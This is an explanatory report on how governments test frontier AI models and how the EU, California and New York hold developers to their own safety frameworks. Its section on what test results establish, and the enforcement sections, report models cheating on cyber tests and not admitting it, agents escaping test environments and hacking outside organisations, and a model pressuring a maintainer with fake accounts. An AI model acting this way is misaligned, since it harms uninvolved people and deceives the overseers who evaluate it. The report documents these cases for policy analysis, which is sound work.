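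The EU's AI Act is closer to this design because it covers tools based on their intended use and requires providers to register any exemption they claim. Researchers will be able to count those exemptions, but they will still have trouble finding providers that never register.

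## Government testing of AI models (2023–2026)

The developers that signed the White House commitments in 2023 promised to let outsiders test their models for dangers. In November of that year, the British and American governments each set up an institute to run such tests. Institute staff examine models directly, whereas the EU leaves most testing to providers and private assessors, and NIST's framework leaves it to the companies that choose to use it. The institutes depend on developers for access to unreleased models and have no power to pass or fail a model.

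### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), originally the AI Safety Institute, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It evaluated more than 30 advanced models in its first two years, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The full *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes AISI's mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of AI's risks, and lists cyberattacks, chemistry and biology among the capabilities the institute tests.

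The US AI Safety Institute was part of NIST. It was announced at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and had an initial budget of $10 million, according to an unofficial reference page, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. In August 2024 the institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

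The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows innovation policy, the Commerce Department also changed CAISI's priorities, making it the industry's main government contact for testing. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the new priorities and had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

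In autumn 2026 the institute got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the institute's tasks, which include evaluating "demonstrable risks" to national security, searching adversaries' systems for backdoors, and guarding against burdensome regulation of American technology by foreign governments. CAISSI is independent of the developers in ISO/IEC terms, because none of them controls it. Its impartiality is more open to doubt, because it has a duty to defend their products abroad.

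### How a pre-release test works

A test begins when a developer gives the institute access to an unreleased model. Developers frequently supply CAISI with versions whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. If a model refuses to discuss nerve agents, testers learn little about what information it could provide to someone who steals it or bypasses the refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

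The May 2026 announcement guarantees no minimum time for testing. The developer normally sets the launch date, so testers may have to drop some experiments. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators under pressure from the pace of development and the rising cost of computing power, as models' abilities become harder to measure.

Government testers choose which risks to examine. CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. A model could do well on tests for all of these risks and still rank job applicants unfairly, a kind of harm that the EU's AI Act and New York's audit law address.

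For some risks, testers can ask a model a fixed set of questions and count the correct answers. For others, they give it a task, such as turning a known flaw in a program into a working attack. They may also want to measure "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. A direct way is to give two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory task, let only one group use the model, and compare how many in each group succeed.

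A score can only be interpreted against a baseline. In an uplift study, the baseline is the performance of the novices who work without the model. Other baselines are the performance of human experts and the scores of models already on the market. If people have used an older model for a year without serious harm, a new model with the same score is less worrying than one that scores twice as high.

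Most results go to the developer and to other parts of government. AISI said it mainly shared results this way in its first two years. NIST describes the American agreements as a way to share information and encourage voluntary product improvements, so a developer might strengthen its safeguards after a bad result without the public learning about it.

The developer then decides whether to release the model. Neither institute issues a licence, and the American agreements are voluntary. A government that wants to stop a release has to use some other legal power, as the US government did in June 2026.

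### Two published results

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published DualChem, the first benchmark (standardised test) from its partnership with the American institute. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and synthesising chemicals. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level knowledge checked them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning a correct answer could help someone make either a useful or a harmful material.

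Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such relationship. Models usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dual-use.

The refusal result may be more useful than the accuracy scores because it identifies a specific weakness that developers could correct. The accuracy scores measure the models' chemistry knowledge, but they do not by themselves establish uplift, which also depends on how well a novice would do without the model and whether that novice could carry out the instructions in a laboratory.

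Even the 67% is an estimate. If the 600 questions were a random sample of all questions of this kind, the standard error would be the square root of 0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 600, or about 1.9 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin of error would be nearly 4 points in either direction. But experts selected the questions, so the margin is valid only if their selection resembles a random one. In its guidance document AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluations are statistically sounder when evaluators explicitly adopt a model for analysing the results, which makes such assumptions visible.

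AISI has also compared closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

This result limits what a pre-release test can achieve. Even if a developer holds back a closed model because testers find it dangerously good at hacking, an open-weight model with similar skills may appear about half a year later, and its developer cannot recall downloaded copies. The institutes can examine an open-weight model without its developer's permission, as CAISI did with both of these models, but testing it after release is too late to stop it from spreading.

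### Guidance for testers and standards for agents

NIST also writes guidance for other evaluators. Besides AI 800-3, it has published AI 800-4, which covers the practices and difficulties of monitoring AI after release. Its draft on measuring uplift, SP 2400-801, is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. This guidance is voluntary, like NIST's risk management framework, but covers the design and analysis of tests in more detail.

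AI agents need different tests from chatbots because they carry out multi-step tasks and can use other software. In February 2026 CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. It covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agents' security and identity, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Identity matters when, for example, a bank receives a payment instruction from an agent and has to establish whose agent it is and what its owner has allowed it to do. An identity standard would give future assessors a criterion they now lack.

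Some of NIST's testing concerns performance more than danger. A programme that began in July 2026 gives researchers a closed environment for comparing AI models, starting with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, evaluate AI before agencies buy it. Agencies can refuse a product that does badly, so these tests can directly affect sales even though no law sets a pass mark.

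### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on cybersecurity and AI on 2 June 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) deals mostly with protecting computer networks, but section 3 gave officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a new process for testing frontier models. NIST had only a consulting role.

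The officials had to develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies. The order does not otherwise define the term.

They also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. It can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help to select those partners. The partners would use this early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

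The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, although some press reports place them before the public release. If a developer plans to give its model to a group of banks on 1 March and to the public in April, the government could have access under the order from 30 January. The order does not specify how long the banks should have the model before the public does.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer that disagrees with the NSA's decision cannot sue under it. The order does not provide an appeal procedure or specify what should happen if the government finds a model dangerous.

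The Congressional Research Service warned that a voluntary process will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria cover too few models, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also pointed out that collecting sensitive details about models in federal computer systems creates a target for hackers.

In October, Mingyan Liu made a different objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, while government agencies still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. An extra assessor would take more time and money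 but would bring in independent expertise without making the benchmarks public.

### How voluntary the process is

An executive order cannot create new legal duties for companies unless an existing law gives the president that power. De Mooy makes this point in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) but doubts that developers feel free to refuse. In June 2026 the government used export controls, which rest on existing law, to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. De Mooy writes that they were unavailable for 19 days. The government then worked closely with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI offered only to selected users for the first two weeks.

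These events cast doubt on how voluntary the reviews are. A developer can decline one without breaking any rule, but it knows that the government can take a model off the market by other means. The law firm Ropes & Gray also expects pressure from competitors, because voluntary schemes that most of an industry joins tend to become the standard by which others judge a company. It adds that foreign developers may hesitate to give their models to an American intelligence agency.

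### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). An official also told CBS News that the framework was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 4 August, representatives of Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to review it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described the document they discussed as a draft.

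Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" for rules on such an important technology. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers had attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the rules to be published. Stan (2026) observed in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview, which gave the big companies a head start in preparing for the rules.

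Officials have said much less about their reasons. Forlini could not establish whether the White House was protecting national security, avoiding comments from outside experts or acting for some other reason. Officials have a good argument for keeping the benchmarks themselves secret. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn to do well on those questions without gaining the broader ability. A published list of hacking tasks could also help attackers.

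That argument does not apply to the procedure. De Mooy compares the framework with export controls on encryption, under which the government published the key length that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods classified. She wants a similar public threshold for AI, release by default when the review period ends, written reasons for any restriction and a right to appeal. None of this would require the government to reveal any test questions. The public threshold is the hardest of these proposals to implement, because the amount of computing power used in training is easy to state in advance but a poor measure of how well a model can hack.

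The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

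The public may also learn less from CAISI than before. De Mooy cites reports that, days after the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI has since published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so if the reports are correct, the instruction may apply only to American models.

### Joint testing and the dispute over British access

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Shared methods matter because two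 institutes can get different scores from the same model if one gives it more time, better tools or clearer instructions.

Two of the members published the results of a joint test that month. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with other models on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a complete attack. The institutes report each success rate with a 95% confidence interval to show which differences between models might be due to chance.

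Cooperation on American models was more fragile. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their latest models until US authorities had tested them. The companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. A senior US official explained that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

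The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could again give AISI early access without defying Washington. The dispute showed that AISI, which has tested more models than almost any other public body, can lose access to the most important ones because of a decision in another country.

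### What a test result can establish

A high score is usually better evidence of a model's abilities than a low one. If a model writes a working attack under controlled conditions, it can write one. A low score shows only that the model did not succeed with the methods the testers tried. They may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time, and a determined criminal might get more out of it.

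High scores are less reliable evidence of a model's ability when models cheat. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks and found that all five did it. Most did not admit it when asked. A model that finds the answer in a file the testers left behind may get credit for a break-in it could not have carried out. Testers can correct for this by reading the record of what the model did, but that takes time, especially for long tasks.

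Testers and developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning it writes down while planning them. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, so misbehaviour may become easier to miss.

Realistic tests can be dangerous. AISI gave AI agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In July 2026, it discovered that some of them had acted against people uninvolved in the test. In the worst case, which AISI (2026) later investigated, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

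AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design before resuming most evaluations around 1 October. These precautions were necessary, but a test with less internet access is less like a real attack, so it may underestimate what a model can do outside the laboratory.

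A test result applies only to the version and safeguards that the institute tested. The developer may retrain the model before release, and customers may connect it to tools that the institute never tried. Testing a model without safeguards shows what it can do, but the institute would need a second test to find out how well the released product prevents misuse.

A government test also does not establish that a model is lawful. The institutes measure capability and behaviour, whereas legal compliance may depend on training data, documentation, the model's intended use or how customers use it. A developer can truthfully advertise a model as "tested by the government" even if the testers found serious problems.

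## Laws that hold developers to their own safety frameworks (2024–2026)

Government testers cannot make a developer act when they find that its model is dangerous. Between 2024 and 2026, the EU, California and New York adopted laws that apply to the most capable models, regardless of what customers use them for. These laws rely on safety frameworks, which are developers' own plans for handling severe risks, and set no limit on how dangerous a model may be. California and New York require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The EU asks for one in a voluntary code that supports binding duties.

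### Why models did not fit the product rules

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by intended use, and a provider can test a system for a purpose such as sorting CVs. But a general-purpose model can rank job applicants, write poems and search software for security flaws, and its developer may never learn which use a customer intends. Putting all such models on the high-risk list would have required developers to assess countless uses in advance, while leaving them out would have meant that nobody had to check a component that thousands of products share. The Act therefore regulates these models in a separate chapter, according to their capabilities, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law, explains.

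A CE mark would not have helped much either, because there was no standard for testing models. For the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, experts have not agreed on a test or on what score would be safe. By October 2026, the Commission had not asked the European standards bodies to write a standard for models.

Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and the signatories of the Seoul commitments later promised to publish their own. A typical framework consists of conditional promises. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, the developer will add certain safeguards before releasing it. Legislators could make such promises binding without working out the right thresholds themselves. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes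 the state's law as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into accountability that the public can monitor and enforce.

### The EU's duties for model providers

The duties for general-purpose models, in Articles 51 to 56, have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model needs the information about the model's limits for the tool's own technical file. Providers of free open-source models need not supply this documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there (Article 54).

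Article 51 creates the stricter class, models with "systemic risk". These have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. A common approximation for language models is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

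Tokens are the words and fragments of words in the training data. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so the model falls just inside the class.

The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will (Article 52). The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for reasons such as its number of users. It needs this option because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing power.

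Article 55 gives providers of these models four further duties:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from its development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The article does not specify how much testing is enough or how much risk may remain. Article 56 leaves those details to codes of practice.

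### What the Code of Practice asks for

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with comments from about 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about two months after the Act's deadline. Its Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Signatories must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

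A signatory first writes its safety framework. For each danger, it defines tiers of risk, normally by what the model can do, and says which safeguards each tier requires. It also estimates when its models will reach higher tiers. It sends the AI Office the full text within five business days of confirming the framework, and must review the framework at least once a year.

Before releasing a model, the provider judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable under its own criteria, with a safety margin for error. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider must reduce it before proceeding. It explains its decision to the AI Office in a model report, which covers the tests, the safeguards, the reasons for release and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The report is normally due by the day of release, so the AI Office does not approve the model in advance. The public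 may see only a summary, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. A provider can also skip outside testing if it searched early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is realistic because there are few qualified testers, but it lets a provider release a model that no outsider has examined. How often that happens will depend on how closely the AI Office checks providers' searches.

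The chapter also covers the provider's own organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four responsibilities that a provider must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A board committee might oversee the risks, the managers who build and release the model would own them, a chief risk officer would support and monitor those managers, and internal auditors would check that the arrangement works. Each needs enough money, staff, information and computing power to do the job. This separation is meant to prevent the person who wants to launch a model from being the only judge of its safety.

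A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The first list of signatories contained no Chinese developer.

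A signatory can use the Code to show that it meets its duties. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and it can take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. But signing does not create a presumption of conformity. The European Parliament points out that only a harmonised standard can do that, so a signatory that follows every measure could in principle still be in breach of Article 55.

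The Act still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign. Meta has to show by other means that it assesses and mitigates systemic risk, and can expect more questions.

### What the AI Office can do

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It usually begins by requesting documents. If the documents are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For these evaluations, it can demand access to the model through the provider's interface, or access to the source code. The British and American institutes do not have these powers.

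The Commission can then require the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a provider for withholding information or access.

The first cases concern two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the first requests went to providers of the most advanced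 models and covered security, external evaluation and how providers monitor use.

Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open in December or slip to January (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Neither company immediately answered Bloomberg's questions.

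### Does the research exemption cover internal tests?

Both incidents happened during testing, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape at that stage. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and lawyers quoted in October argued that the Act therefore does not cover such incidents. The definition of a general-purpose model supports this argument because it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

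The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested another theory, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support because it expressly covers systemic risks from a model's *development*. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission also treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run. A company could answer that Article 55 applies only to providers, and that nobody is the provider of a model that has never been released.

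Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as the temporary testing of a *system* for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent's accidental escape fits that definition poorly, even if the agent breaks into a real company.

Whether the exemption applies could therefore depend on when each model was released. If the model was already on sale, the exemption would be much harder to invoke. For an unreleased model, the lawyers' reading is closer to the wording, but it would leave the AI Office powerless at the stage when developers often run models with reduced safeguards.

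### California's SB 53

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor to California's law. The bill would have required annual third-party audits, the ability to shut a model down fully, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Newsom then commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. He signed the law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

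SB 53 covers "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would need about eight times as much computing to reach that threshold. Most duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, secures its model weights, responds to incidents and governs its internal use of models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A company that materially changes its framework must publish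 the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. SB 53 requires no outside check, so the report may state that none did. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that these filings could become a formality unless the office analyses them.

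The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, up to $1 million per violation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that legislators removed the attorney general's power to write rules under the law, and instead asked the Department of Technology to recommend changes for the legislature to make.

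### New York's RAISE Act

The first version of New York's law was stricter. It would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation. The amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, repealed that text and replaced it with a new article much closer to California's law. The new article takes effect on 1 January 2027.

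New York's thresholds for computing power and revenue match California's. According to the risk-management publisher IRMI, the law applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. Large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework, and all frontier developers must publish reports on their models. Incident reports are due within 72 hours and must state whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. These incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Private citizens cannot sue under the law.

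| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Extra revenue test for the main duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office under the Code | Published | Published |
| Outside evaluation | Under the Code, with two exceptions | Not required | Not required |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days | 72 hours |
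| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York has a new oversight office to run its scheme. Unlike California's attorney general, the office can write rules. It made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law, due to take effect in 2027.

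### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that this rating triggered special safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

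OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), and said the model lacked such autonomy. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and that, without a definitive test for this autonomy, it had relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

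OpenAI's admission about the wording supports its critics, since a company should clarify its framework before a release depends on it. The admission about testing may matter more, because even if OpenAI's reading is correct, an outsider would have to trust its experts' judgment that the condition for the safeguards was not met.

### An incident below the threshold

California said the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York uses the same injury test for loss of control, so its shorter reporting deadline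 would not by itself have led to a report. In August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, turned to older laws. He opened an investigation in August, subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and sued on 16 November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state calls OpenAI a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive. The state wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices at issue. Johnson (2026), in *California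 sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Neither journalist mentions a claim under SB 53.

OpenAI told Boone that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company said it had published technical and independent reports since the hack, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

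### When the developer sets the criterion

Under the two state laws, an authority mainly compares what a developer wrote with what it did. It can penalise a company that promised a safeguard but did not implement it, or that made misleading statements about its compliance. It has much less power over a company that promised little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 basically requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it.

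Holding developers to their own frameworks can discourage clear promises. If OpenAI's framework had stated from the start that the safeguards applied only to highly autonomous models, the Midas Project would have had no case, but the risk from GPT-5.3-Codex would have been the same. A company's lawyers may conclude that the next framework should contain more conditions and fewer numbers. Publishing the frameworks partly counters this, because customers, journalists and employees can compare them and ask why one has become weaker.

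Outsiders have difficulty checking whether a developer has kept even a clear promise. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger AI rules, but events in 2026 support its point. The Midas Project built its case from documents that OpenAI had published, and the public learned of the Hugging Face hack from the companies.

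Supporters see the laws as a way to gather evidence for better rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that legislators may lock in bad policy if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards, and requires them to disclose the evidence. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for a first law if the disclosures are detailed enough to learn from. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government learns of serious incidents.

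EU law relies less on the developer's own criterion. A provider sets its own risk tiers under the Code, but Article 55 of the Act separately requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The AI Office can therefore object that a framework is too weak even if the provider followed it fully. To justify that objection, the AI Office would need its own view of how much risk is acceptable, because neither the Act nor the Code specifies this.

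## Late European standards and postponed duties (2023–2026)

The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Conformity assessment for most high-risk AI systems was due to become compulsory the same day. An amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed it because the standards that turn the AI Act's general requirements into criteria were late. Many of the authorities and assessment bodies that would apply those criteria were also late.

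### How the standards fell behind

CEN and CENELEC, its sister organisation for electrical standards, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. On 22 May 2023 the Commission asked them to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. Legislators adopted the AI Act a year after the request, so the experts began drafting while the law's wording could still change.

The European Commission described a review of the draft standards in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials assessed every draft against a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. The checklist requires standards to leave no room for arbitrary choices and to have reproducible tests. The officials found problems with the drafts' structure, scope and level of detail in the technical requirements,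 and with how the standards fitted together.

It is hard to decide how detailed an AI standard should be. If a standard only requires the maker of a recruitment tool to choose suitable measures of accuracy, a tester has no grounds for failing the tool. But it would make little sense to set the same maximum error rate for recruitment tools and systems that rank emergency calls.

The April 2025 deadline passed without a finished standard. In June the Commission replaced its request with one based on the Act's final text and required CEN and CENELEC to report progress every six months.

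A European standard normally goes through a public enquiry, a formal vote by the national standards bodies and ratification. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the AI standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in the public enquiry could skip the formal vote. These measures save months, but they give the national bodies fewer chances to object to a text that will have legal effects.

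### What EN 18286 gives a provider

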